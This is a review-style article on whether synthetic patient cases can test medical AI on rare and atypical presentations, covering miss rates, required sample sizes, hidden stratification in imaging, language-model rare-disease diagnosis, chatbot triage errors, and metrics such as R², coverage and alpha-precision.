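# Testing Medical AI on Synthetic Clinical Cases: Do They Reproduce Rare Presentations?

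## Synthetic clinical cases and why rare presentations are hard to test

A synthetic case is an artificial patient record, image, report or conversation that describes no actual person. Developers of medical AI, such as programs that read electrocardiograms and language models that suggest diagnoses, test their systems on synthetic cases. They do this because privacy rules restrict who may see real patient records, and the records they can obtain include few patients with rare or unusual illnesses. A generator is a program that produces synthetic cases from written rules, patient data or a prompt. A generator's source data are the real patient data used to build or train it.

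Developers also use synthetic cases to train AI systems, where flaws in the cases matter less than they do in testing. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes a training set of 34,666 synthetic rare-disease cases. The team took the signs that public databases link to each disease, combined them into plausible patients, and added unrelated signs at random as distractors. If some of those patients are unrealistic, the trained system may still do well, and a later test on real patients will show whether it does. In a test, the synthetic case replaces the real patient, so mistakes in the case distort the score. *SYNRARE* (Truong and Röttger, 2026) describes a tool for testing, built on Synthea, an existing simulator of patient records. The user sets how far patients with a rare disease differ from patients with common ones, then runs diagnostic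 algorithms on the resulting records.

### Three kinds of rare presentation

A "rare presentation" can be a rare disease, a common disease with unusual signs, or an unusual combination of conditions in one patient. A generator can reproduce one kind and fail on another, so they need to be considered separately.

Hereditary angioedema is a rare genetic disorder that causes attacks of swelling in the skin, the gut and sometimes the throat, where it can suffocate the patient. *Early Diagnosis of Hereditary Angioedema in Japan* gives a global prevalence of about 1 in 50,000 and a mean delay in Japan of 15.6 years between first symptoms and diagnosis. Attacks in the gut look like gastroenteritis or appendicitis, and this confusion led to unnecessary surgery in 24.7% of patients in one study cited by *Advances in hereditary angioedema in the modern treatment era in China*, a review of Chinese studies.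 Each rare disease affects few people, but *Proactive identification of rare diseases* puts the number of such diseases at up to 10,000 and the number of people affected at 263 to 446 million worldwide. Statisticians use "the tail" to mean the many diagnoses or combinations that each occur in very few patients. A generator that works from written medical knowledge can produce a patient with hereditary angioedema because textbooks describe the disease, but one hospital's records may contain no cases for a generator to learn from.

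Heart attacks without chest pain pose a different difficulty, because the disease itself is common and appears in every hospital's records. In *Absence of chest discomfort in type 1 NSTEMI patients*, Altstidl, Günes-Altan and colleagues (2025) studied 888 consecutive patients at a German hospital who had the type of heart attack that lacks the classic elevation on the electrocardiogram. Of these, 81.0% reported chest pain or pressure, 12.2% were breathless without it, and 6.9% had only other symptoms, such as pain in the upper abdomen. In-hospital mortality was 4.2% among patients with chest discomfort, compared with 9.3% in the breathless group and 11.5% in the group with other symptoms. The breathless group also waited longer for treatment, with a median time from diagnosis to the catheter laboratory of 23.5 hours, compared with about 5 hours for patients with chest discomfort. However,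 the delay accounted for only about 8% of the difference in serious complications. Patients without chest discomfort were older and more often diabetic or anaemic, so their poorer general health probably explains much of the excess risk. Differences in care can begin before patients reach hospital. In *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration*, a study of 5,418 calls about heart-attack patients, an emergency ambulance went to 90% of those with chest pain and 40% of those without.

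Doctors call such presentations atypical, though they do not agree on what the word means. Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, reviewed 56 papers and found that only 34 of them explained how they identified an atypical presentation. Their own scheme sorts a patient's features into four classes:

- primary features, which every textbook lists, such as chest pain in a heart attack;
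- suggestive features, which are not primary but still bring the disease to mind, such as fluid on the lungs;
- uncommon features, which belong to the disease but seldom appear;
- chameleon features, which point to some other disease.

A heart attack whose only symptom is throat discomfort has only uncommon features. A stroke with purely psychiatric symptoms has both uncommon and chameleon features, which makes it a harder case.

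The hard part for a generator is assigning atypical presentations to the right patients. Altstidl and colleagues found that women and patients with diabetes, anaemia or atrial fibrillation were more likely to lack chest discomfort. A generator that removed chest pain from a random 19% of its heart attack cases would match the overall rate but give the atypical presentation to the wrong patients.

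The third kind is a combination in which one condition hides another. *Pernicious Anemia Resulting in Intramedullary Hemolysis, Masking Underlying Polycythemia Vera* (Rohner, Schnegg-Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a 48-year-old woman who came to a Swiss emergency department exhausted and with too few blood cells of every type. Her haemoglobin was 39 g/L (120 to 160 is normal), and her vitamin B12 was severely low. The doctors replaced the vitamin, and four months later her haemoglobin was 163 and her platelet count had risen from 81 to 568, above the normal ceiling of 400. A genetic test then helped establish that she had polycythemia vera, a blood cancer that raises blood counts. The deficiency had hidden the cancer by keeping her counts low. A bone marrow sample from her first admission had already shown signs of the cancer, but the doctors took them for a reaction to the deficiency.

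Textbooks describe both of her conditions, but neither usual description matches her first blood count. A generator that simply combined the two lists of findings would produce a patient whose counts were both high and low. There are also very many possible combinations, since 10,000 diseases make roughly 50 million pairs, without counting groups of three. Some masking combinations are common, though. Iron deficiency shrinks red blood cells and B12 deficiency enlarges them, so a patient with both can have cells of normal size, as *Micronutrient Networks in Nutritional Anemia* points out. Among 119,139 children in the laboratory records used in *Anaemia and its association with iron, vitamin B12 and folate deficiency*, 29.0% were deficient in both iron and B12, more than were deficient in either one alone. How rare a combination is depends on the population, and a generator built on one population's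 data reflects that population's frequencies.

### Miss rates and averages

The miss rate, the share of patients with a condition whom the system fails to identify, is the most important measure for these patients. It equals one minus sensitivity, the more common term in medical papers. Accuracy is the share of correct answers across everyone in the test. When few people have the condition, nearly all of those correct answers are about people who do not have it.

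A large Swedish test shows how far apart the two can lie. Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, ran an AI model on the electrocardiograms of 24,511 emergency patients, of whom 467 had a blocked coronary artery. The model's accuracy was 98.1%. It missed 224 of the 467, a miss rate of 48%. In all, the model classified 24,050 patients correctly; a program that answered "no blockage" every time would have got 24,044 right. Accuracy barely separates the two, although one finds half the blockages and the other finds none. (The standard electrocardiogram criteria did worse than the model on the same patients, with a miss rate of 77%.)

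The same effect occurs within the miss rate. The overall miss rate is an average of the rates in each group of patients, with each group weighted by its share of the cases. Suppose a system misses 5% of heart attacks with chest discomfort and 50% of those without. With the 81-to-19 split in the German data, the overall miss rate is 0.81 × 5% + 0.19 × 50%, or about 13.6%, which might prompt someone to look closer. If the atypical group made up only 1% of cases, the overall rate would be 5.45%. Few readers of a test report would distinguish that from 5%, even though the system would still miss half of the atypical cases.

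Developers can find such a group only if the test set contains it. Lindow and colleagues enrolled people whose main complaint was chest pain. That was a sensible choice for their question, but it excluded heart attacks in people who came in with a different main complaint.

### How many real patients a test needs

For a condition that affects 1 person in 50,000, a test set of 10,000 unselected patients will contain an average of 10,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.2 cases. About 82% of such test sets will contain no cases, so they cannot be used to estimate the system's miss rate for that condition.

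The next step is to ask how many cases would be enough. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula for a study that observes no bad events. They had side effects of new treatments in mind, but the mathematics is the same for missed diagnoses. If the true miss rate is π, and the cases are independent, the chance that a system gets through *n* cases without a miss is (1 − π)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the developer needs enough cases that a system with a true miss rate of 5% would have less than a 5% chance of a clean run:

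0.95ⁿ < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

That makes 59 cases, all correctly identified. At 1 case per 50,000 people, a developer would have to test about 2.95 million unselected patients to expect 59 cases. *Beyond Swelling* reports a more recent pooled estimate for hereditary angioedema of 1.22 per 100,000, which raises the number of patients to about 4.8 million.

The requirement of 59 cases assumes that the system misses none of them. One miss raises it to 93 cases, or about 4.65 million patients. Even a good system may well miss one, since a system with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 cases without a miss. Small studies, by contrast, can make a system look better than it is. Ten cases without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 26%. Carter and Woolson repeat an older warning that zero false negatives in a small diagnostic study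 can produce "unreasonable optimism".

The difficulty of collecting 59 cases differs greatly between the three kinds of rare presentation. At the German rate, 59 heart attacks without chest discomfort would turn up among about 310 heart-attack patients, which that one hospital would see in roughly two years. For polycythemia vera masked by a vitamin B12 deficiency, Rohner and colleagues found more than 20 published case reports, mostly from between the 1940s and the late 1980s. Nobody can now confirm the cancer in many of the old reports, so there may not be 59 usable published cases.

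Developers can avoid testing 3 million unselected patients by gathering known cases from specialist clinics and patient registries. For many rare diseases this is the better approach, and where it works there is less need for synthetic cases. But known cases include only patients whose disease a doctor recognised. In Japan the diagnosed prevalence of hereditary angioedema is about 1 in 250,000, which suggests that doctors have found only a fifth of the patients. The rest are probably not a random sample of people with the disease, and a diagnostic AI would be most useful to them. Ordinary records list them as having something else, so a system that misses their disease is scored as correct.

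### How much testing cleared devices have had

Most medical AI on the market has not been publicly tested at anything near this scale. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI-enabled device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and then observes how the device performs instead of using old records, although their breakdown lists four of the 34 as retrospective. Twelve had posted results, and three had measured patient outcomes such as death or readmission. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

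The trials were also small. Twenty-five of the 34 enrolled 500 people or fewer, and only nine reported results for any subgroup. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the count relies on public registries, so it leaves out studies that manufacturers ran privately and may miss published ones that nobody registered.

The studies that manufacturers do summarise for the regulator are mostly of modest size too. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries for 691 devices. The median sample size was 300 among summaries that gave one, and of those that gave the timing of data collection, more than four in five used only retrospective data. Even the largest sample, 374,160 people, would include only seven or eight with a 1-in-50,000 condition if its participants were unselected.

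### What generators offer

Three kinds of generator might help with the shortage of rare cases. Simulators built from medical knowledge, such as Synthea, create patients from written rules about how diseases begin, progress and present. Generators trained on patient data learn its statistical patterns and use them to produce new records or images, though Gu, Zhang and Wang (2025) warn in *Beyond the Norm* that common designs tend to produce typical samples and represent extremes poorly. Language models write cases from a prompt, or play a patient who answers the tested system's questions.

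Any of these can supply 59 cases of hereditary angioedema, or 59,000, without waiting for patients. But the formula that gives 59 assumes that the cases are independent and drawn from the patients the developer wants to make a claim about. Fifty-nine rewordings of one textbook description are closer to one case than to 59, and generating more of them does not help. The fidelity and coverage of synthetic cases therefore matter more than their number. Fidelity is how closely the cases match the statistical and clinical patterns of real data, and coverage is the share of the kinds of case in real data that also appear in the synthetic set. A set can have high fidelity on average and still leave out the heart attack without chest pain or the cancer behind the vitamin deficiency.

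## How clinical AI performs on rare and atypical patients

Generating rare cases is worthwhile only if medical AI does worse on unusual patients than on ordinary ones, and if its errors on them are harmful. Researchers have looked for such errors in image classifiers, language models that diagnose, and consumer chatbots that tell people how urgently they need care. How well these systems perform depends largely on what makes the patient unusual.

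### Hidden stratification in medical images

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, showed how good average performance can conceal poor performance on some cases. Medical datasets label images coarsely, so one label, such as "lung cancer", covers tumours that look quite different from each other. A classifier may handle most of them well and one group badly, a problem the paper calls hidden stratification. Because the groups aren't labelled, researchers don't compute a miss rate for each one.

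Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. The team examined a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then sorted every pneumothorax in the test set by whether the image showed a drain.

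The team measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Eighty per cent of the positive images showed a drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients already diagnosed and treated. The other 20% came from untreated patients, whose lives were at risk. To claim a miss rate below 5%, a developer would need at least 59 untreated cases, which would take about 295 positive images from a source like this one.

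*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) supports this explanation. It found the same pattern in two collections of X-rays and used it to explain why pneumothorax classifiers perform differently on men and women. When the test images were balanced for chest drains, the difference between the sexes was no longer significant.

In a set of 643 hip fractures, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report a miss rate of 1.9% overall and 10% for subtle fractures, although there were only 38 subtle fractures, so 10% is about four patients. Small groups do not always fare badly, however. In a third dataset, of arm and leg X-rays, only 11% of the abnormal images showed metal hardware, yet the classifier's AUC was 0.98 on these images, against 0.91 overall, because metal is easy to see. Small size does much harm only when the group is also hard to recognise, badly labelled or missing a helpful cue.

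Newer systems that answer questions about images in words also have trouble with pneumothorax. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five open models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about ChestX-ray14 images. Two of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered "no" for all 432 images with a pneumothorax, often fluently describing the signs they had supposedly ruled out. MedGemma-4B found 38% of these pneumothoraces and Lingshu-7B found 67%. The first two models also missed all 432 pneumothoraces in a second collection, where radiologists had outlined each one by hand.

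The averages did little to hide how poorly those two models performed, since they scored 53% and 52% overall when guessing would score 50%. MedGemma better illustrates the paper's title because it had the highest overall accuracy of the five, 70%, but missed 62% of the pneumothoraces. These are small models, and size did help MedGemma, whose 27-billion-parameter version found 57% of the pneumothoraces rather than 38%. But a Qwen model ten times larger than the first found only 19 of the 432.

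### Language models on rare diseases

In tests on rare diseases, a system usually receives a description of a patient and returns a ranked list of diagnoses. The most common score is the share of cases in which the right disease comes first.

In 2025, general-purpose language models were less accurate than specialist software at diagnosing genetic diseases. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) tested seven of these models on 5,213 published cases covering 378 genetic diseases in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, ranked the correct disease first in 23.6% of cases. Exomiser, a program that matches a patient's coded signs against the recorded signs of each disease, did so in 35.5% without using genetic data.

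Systems built for rare disease have since done much better. DeepRare, developed mainly in Shanghai, has a language model search the medical literature, disease databases and past cases, form hypotheses, and then search again for evidence against them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested it on 6,401 cases from eight datasets in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (2025) and reported an average score of 57%. The version published in *Nature*, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), adds a comparison on 168 cases with genetic data, where DeepRare scored 69.1% and Exomiser 55.9%. ICT&health's *DeepRare AI outperforms physicians in rare disease diagnosis* reports that DeepRare scored 64.4% on 163 complex cases, while five physicians with more than ten years' experience scored 54.6%.

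DeepRare's average covers a wide spread, though. Zhao and colleagues expected cases from research papers to be the easiest, because the patients who appear in papers are often typical and well documented, and cases from hospitals to be the hardest. The results on seven public datasets bear this out only in part:

| Dataset | Where the cases came from | Cases | Right disease ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
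| MME | research papers | 40 | 70% |
| LIRICAL | research papers | 370 | 56% |
| DDD | research papers | 2,283 | 48% |
| MyGene2 | uploads by patients | 146 | 76% |
| RAMEDIS | uploads by scientists | 624 | 73% |
| HMS | a German outpatient clinic | 88 | 57% |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare | a Boston hospital | 1,875 | 29% |

The Boston records gave by far the lowest score, but the German clinic's patients were no harder than those in papers.

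Diagnostic accuracy varies between datasets partly because some contain rarer diseases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies with 39,529 cases and found that models ranked the right disease first in 43.3% of them. Pooled accuracy was 21.7% on a dataset where 53% of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, and 52.0% on another where 29% do. A third dataset had nearly the same share of these ultra-rare diseases as the second, but accuracy on it was only 16% to 20%. It had one case per disease, while the second had many cases of some diseases. The meta-analysis rates every result as at high risk of bias, usually because the model may have seen the published test cases during training, so real performance could be lower.

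*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for liteOdyssey, a system from much the same group that gives a language model a written diagnostic procedure and access to medical databases. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, liteOdyssey ranked the right disease first in 59.3% of 1,243 public cases covering 722 diseases, compared with 26.5% for GPT-5.4 alone. The group then adapted the procedure for 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whose doctors have not found a diagnosis. With GPT-5.3, the system scored 20.4% and the model alone 16.7%. Low scores are unsurprising because ordinary medical care had already failed these patients. But the system's advantage also shrank, from 33 percentage points on the public cases to fewer than 4 on these patients, who had atypical illnesses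 affecting several organs.

Even a small number of new diagnoses is useful to patients with undiagnosed rare diseases. Hembree (2026), in *When AI Gives Dead-End Medical Cases Another Look*, reports that researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI used AI to reanalyse 376 paediatric rare-disease cases that specialists had been unable to solve. The work led to 18 confirmed diagnoses, about 5% of the cases.

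Diagnostic accuracy also depends on how the case is written. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built RaDaR, a model trained on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones. At one Beijing hospital, RaDaR included the right disease in its first five suggestions for 67% of real patients when given the full text of their records, but for only 35% when given just a list of coded signs. The drop was similar or larger at two other hospitals. DeepRare, which works from coded signs, scored 21 to 35 percentage points below RaDaR on the same patients. Chen and colleagues attributed part of that gap to details lost when the text was converted to codes. In their randomised trial, 76 doctors each diagnosed five cases, and those with RaDaR and the internet were right 21 percentage points more often than those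 with the internet alone.

### Triage by consumer chatbots

Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care, and under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs. Consumer chatbots advise patients directly, so no clinician is there to catch this error.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 short cases, and the team ran each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. Four cases were clear emergencies involving either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each presented with and without test results. In 33 of the 64 responses to these cases (52%), the tool told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. But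 in a further 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it never recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In another small test, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini also sent all five textbook emergencies to hospital.

The tool handled dramatic emergencies well and failed on those that were still developing, as the premise predicts. But this contrast is based on two illnesses, and 28 of the 33 errors came from the asthma case.

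In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four emergencies to six models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro). With the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, the rate rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with a single letter, the rate was 21%.

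Every prose answer scored as a miss had advised the patient to get care the same day, and most advice on these cases was conditional, such as to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high. The scoring had to reduce that advice to a single letter, and the result was C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. The 52% is therefore poor evidence of how often chatbots endanger people in practice. Some of the weakness is still real, because with the original prompt, the six models told the asthma patient without test results to go to the emergency department in only 4 of 12 attempts.

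Results for more recent models are better but not reassuring. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 comparison on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. A chatbot's stated confidence does little to help spot such errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases where they under-triaged a psychiatric emergency, and in 96% of their answers overall.

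### Changing one thing in a familiar case

Testers cannot tell from a low score on unusual cases why the system failed. To find out, they can take a case the system handles correctly, change one detail, and check whether the answer changes when it should.

Kale and Bajwa did this with X-rays. They kept the question and replaced the image with another patient's, chosen so that the correct answer was now the opposite. As a control, they made small changes to the original image that should not matter, such as a slight rotation. Their measure is the difference between two rates:

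grounding = P(answer changes after the swap) − P(answer changes after the small edit)

A system that relied fully on the image would score 1, and one that ignored it would score 0. Lingshu scored 0.46 and MedGemma 0.42, while HuatuoGPT-Vision scored 0.09 and Qwen 0.08. The last two usually gave the same answer whichever patient's X-ray they had.

Ramaswamy and colleagues altered some versions of each case so that the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were both reasonable, this increased the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. The effect on safety was modest, since 30 of the 32 shifted answers were still acceptable, and there was no significant effect in clear cases. Adding normal blood test results had a larger effect when a patient described suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line message in all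 16 versions without the results and in none of the 16 with them, although the results have no bearing on the danger.

These edits to the text did not change the correct answer, so they show only that irrelevant details can sway a system. A harder test would change a fact so that the usual diagnosis becomes wrong. The right fact to change depends on the cause of failure being tested.

### Three causes of failure and how to expose them

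**Some diseases appear seldom or never in a system's training data.** In the meta-analysis, MINT, a model trained specially for diagnosis, ranked the right disease first in 47.6% of cases when the disease was in its training data and 7.0% when it was not. The liteOdyssey tests also suggest that unfamiliarity with a disease limits accuracy. GPT-5.4 alone scored 10.7% on 150 cases of diseases that the researchers could not find in Orphanet, a standard catalogue of rare diseases. It scored 60.7% with databases to search and a procedure to follow, but a better prompt without the databases did not improve its score.

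A test case for missing knowledge needs a rare or newly described disease with enough of its usual signs that a specialist could name it. If the presentation were also atypical, a wrong answer could come from either the missing knowledge or the unusual signs. The case should not be a rewritten case report, because the original may have been in the system's training data. If the score rises sharply when the test is repeated with reference material, missing knowledge was probably the problem.

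A system relies on a **shortcut** when it uses a cue that tends to accompany the disease in its training data but is not part of it, such as the chest drain in pneumothorax. To detect this, testers need cases of pneumothorax with and without a drain, and cases without pneumothorax with and without a drain, and they must report results for each of the four groups separately. If a generator copies the 80% share of pneumothorax cases with drains from its source data, it will reproduce the shortcut, and the tested system will look better than it is. Someone must first suspect the cue, however. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drains because a radiologist looked at the errors. A simple clustering program could also have pointed to them, since 17% of the images in its high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in its low-error group.

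**Anchoring on the common diagnosis.** The system has encountered the rare disease before, and the case contains evidence for it, but the system chooses a more familiar explanation. Of the three, this has the least direct evidence. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. That looks like anchoring on a moderate asthma attack, though a chatbot's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at its answer.

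A test for anchoring needs cases in which two diagnoses compete. For example, a patient with hereditary angioedema might have belly pain and vomiting that suggest appendicitis, but also a history of similar attacks that passed on their own and a parent with unexplained swelling. The test also needs a matching case without that history, in which the patient does have appendicitis, because otherwise a system that always named the rare disease would pass. Finally, it needs a plain description of hereditary angioedema. A system that names the disease from the plain description but answers "appendicitis" in the first case probably has the knowledge and is failing to use it.

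Cases made up only of characteristic signs cannot show how a model performs on rare and atypical patients. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier study of 63 "textbook-like" descriptions, each built from two to five typical signs of a genetic disease. Language models included the right disease in their first ten suggestions 81% to 89% of the time. On the 5,213 published cases, the best model did so 36.8% of the time. The models and diseases differed, so the style of the cases does not explain the whole gap. But a language model asked for "a patient with disease X" could easily write cases like the 63 textbook-like ones.

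Some failures don't fit neatly under any of the three causes. Kale and Bajwa examined the internal activity of the two models that found no pneumothoraces. A simple statistical test on that activity could partly identify which images had a pneumothorax, so the models answered "no" even though some of the information was present internally.

### Which parts of the premise hold

Rarity alone is a poor predictor of whether a model will miss a diagnosis. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), general-purpose models did better on rare diseases than on common ones. DeepSeek-R1 ranked the right disease first in 34.0% of rare cases and 23.0% of common ones, and GPT-4o did so in 29.4% and 18.8%. The rare and common cases came from different datasets, so this does not show that rare diseases are easier to diagnose. But a rare disease with distinctive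 signs may well be easier to name than a common one with vague symptoms, and systems such as DeepRare now match or beat experienced doctors on rare cases of that kind.

The premise holds for three narrower groups: patients who lack the cue a system relies on, patients with diseases so rare or new that the system has little information about them, and patients whose doctors have already failed to diagnose them. The language-model studies offer surprisingly little evidence on common diseases with unusual signs, such as a heart attack without chest pain. The closest example is the asthma case, and doctors disagree about its correct answer.

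The evidence that the failures are the most dangerous ones is also incomplete. The untreated pneumothoraces support this claim well. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review from October 2026, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17% and no serious harm attributed to the tools. But the studies behind those rates each covered 126 to 877 assessments, too few to show much about rare, serious harm.

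## Measuring whether synthetic patients resemble real ones

Developers usually publish a few scores to show that their synthetic cases resemble real ones. Most of these scores are averages, and an average can stay high even when every rare case is missing. Suppose a hospital's records contain 103 diagnoses. Three are common, with frequencies of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, and the other 100 are rare, with a frequency of 0.0005 each (1 patient in 2,000). A generator reproduces the three common diagnoses exactly but never produces a rare one. If the rare diagnoses occur independently, about 5% of real patients have at least one (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰), but no synthetic patient does.

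### Agreement of diagnosis frequencies

The simplest check compares how often each diagnosis appears in the real and the synthetic data. Developers often summarise the agreement with R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(rᵢ − sᵢ)² ÷ Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²

Here rᵢ is the real frequency of diagnosis i, sᵢ is its synthetic frequency, and r̄ is the average of the real frequencies. A perfect match gives R² = 1. In the example, only the rare diagnoses have errors, and their squared errors add up to 100 × 0.0005² = 0.000025. The denominator is about 0.205, so R² is about 0.9999.

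The rare diagnoses barely affect R² because the formula squares each error. If the generator got the most common diagnosis wrong by one percentage point, R² would fall four times as much as if it left out all 100 rare ones.

Synthetic patients generated from real records can score well overall even when most diagnosis codes are missing. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared five generators on a Boston hospital's intensive-care records, which use 6,955 diagnosis codes. One generator scored an R² of 0.98, although its sample contained only 35% of the codes. When the team sorted the codes into ten equal groups by frequency and calculated R² for each, agreement for every generator was strong in the most common group and fell towards zero in the rarest ones.

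Reporting R² by group is therefore a clear improvement, but it doesn't always work. In the invented example, all the rare diagnoses have the same frequency, so the denominator for that group is zero and R² is undefined. The ratio sᵢ ÷ rᵢ is easier to interpret. In this example, it is 1 for each common diagnosis and 0 for each rare one.

Merging codes can also hide the problem. Jiang and colleagues point out that many earlier comparisons merged the 6,955 codes into 1,071 broader categories. One of those categories contains both a harmless fast heartbeat and ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes without treatment. A generator could leave out ventricular fibrillation and still match the category's frequency.

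### Coverage

In the example, 3 of the 103 real diagnoses appear in the synthetic data, so coverage is 3 ÷ 103, or about 3%. The low coverage reveals that most of the diagnoses are missing, which R² does not show.

But coverage depends on sample size. Jiang and colleagues looked for the codes of 45,517 real patients in samples of about 10,000 synthetic ones. If only one of the real patients has a code, even a perfect generator has only about a 20% chance of producing it in a sample that small. A coverage of 35% is therefore hard to interpret on its own. It would be fairer to compare it with the coverage of a random sample of 10,000 real patients.

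Coverage also depends on what counts as a kind of case. Heart attacks with and without chest pain can have the same diagnosis code, so a synthetic set with only the classic presentation could have full coverage by code. To find the gap, a developer has to list presentations as well as diagnoses, preferably before generating any cases. A kind of case also counts as covered once the set has a single synthetic patient of that kind, but testing the miss rate requires at least 59.

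In *Beyond Fidelity*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) present ScoreCard, a toolkit they built at the FDA for comparing images, which have no codes to count. It measures features such as brightness and texture and uses them to plot each image as a point on a two-dimensional map. It then draws the tightest outline with no inward dents around the real points and another around the synthetic points. Coverage is the area the two outlines share, divided by the total area they enclose together.

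This method can mislead in two ways. A few extreme synthetic images can stretch the outline around a large empty area, which then counts as covered. The map also keeps only the two main directions in which the images vary, so a small tumour that appears in only a few images may barely change their positions on it.

### The classifier test

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones. Jiang and colleagues train it on one group of patients, measure its accuracy on another, and convert the result to a score:

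score = 1 − 2 × |0.5 − accuracy|

If the classifier can only guess, its accuracy is 0.5 and the score is 1. If it is always right, the score is 0.

This test can expose unrealistic combinations that R² does not detect. The generator with an R² of 0.98 scored only 0.06, so the classifier was right about 97% of the time. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had matched the frequencies of common diagnoses without combining them as they are combined in real records.

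The test is much weaker at detecting that rare cases are missing. Suppose that in the invented example the synthetic records match the real ones in every other respect. A classifier would do best by calling a record real if it contains a rare diagnosis and synthetic if it does not. With equal numbers of each, it would correctly label all the synthetic records and 5% of the real ones, for an accuracy of 52.4%. The generator would score 0.95.

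The score also depends on the classifier. *TabDLM* (2026) uses logistic regression, which adds up the evidence from each variable separately, so it can miss an implausible combination of values that each look normal. Jiang and colleagues used one type of classifier for generators that produce a series of visits and another for those that produce a single summary, so scores are hard to compare between the two groups. A low score could result from a medical impossibility or from a formatting habit that would make no difference to a diagnosis, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

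### Alpha-precision and beta-recall

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) proposed one measure of fidelity and another of coverage in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* Both use the α-support of a dataset, which is the smallest region that contains a share α of its probability. For example, the 0.9-support of the real data contains the most typical 90% of real patients.

- α-precision, written P_α, is the share of synthetic patients who fall inside the α-support of the real data.
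- β-recall, written R_β, is the share of real patients who fall inside the β-support of the synthetic data.

A perfect generator puts 90% of its patients in the region that holds 90% of real ones, so its P₀.₉ is 0.9, not 1. Alaa and colleagues proved that P_α = α and R_β = β at every setting if and only if the real and synthetic distributions are identical. To get a single number, they measure the gap between the actual and ideal values across all settings, double it and subtract the result from 1.

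High β-recall does not guarantee good coverage of rare cases, although some users assume it does. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* (2024), for instance, interprets a high score as evidence that the generator has captured rare cases too. In the invented example, with β set to 1, the synthetic support contains every real patient except those with a rare diagnosis, so recall is 95%.

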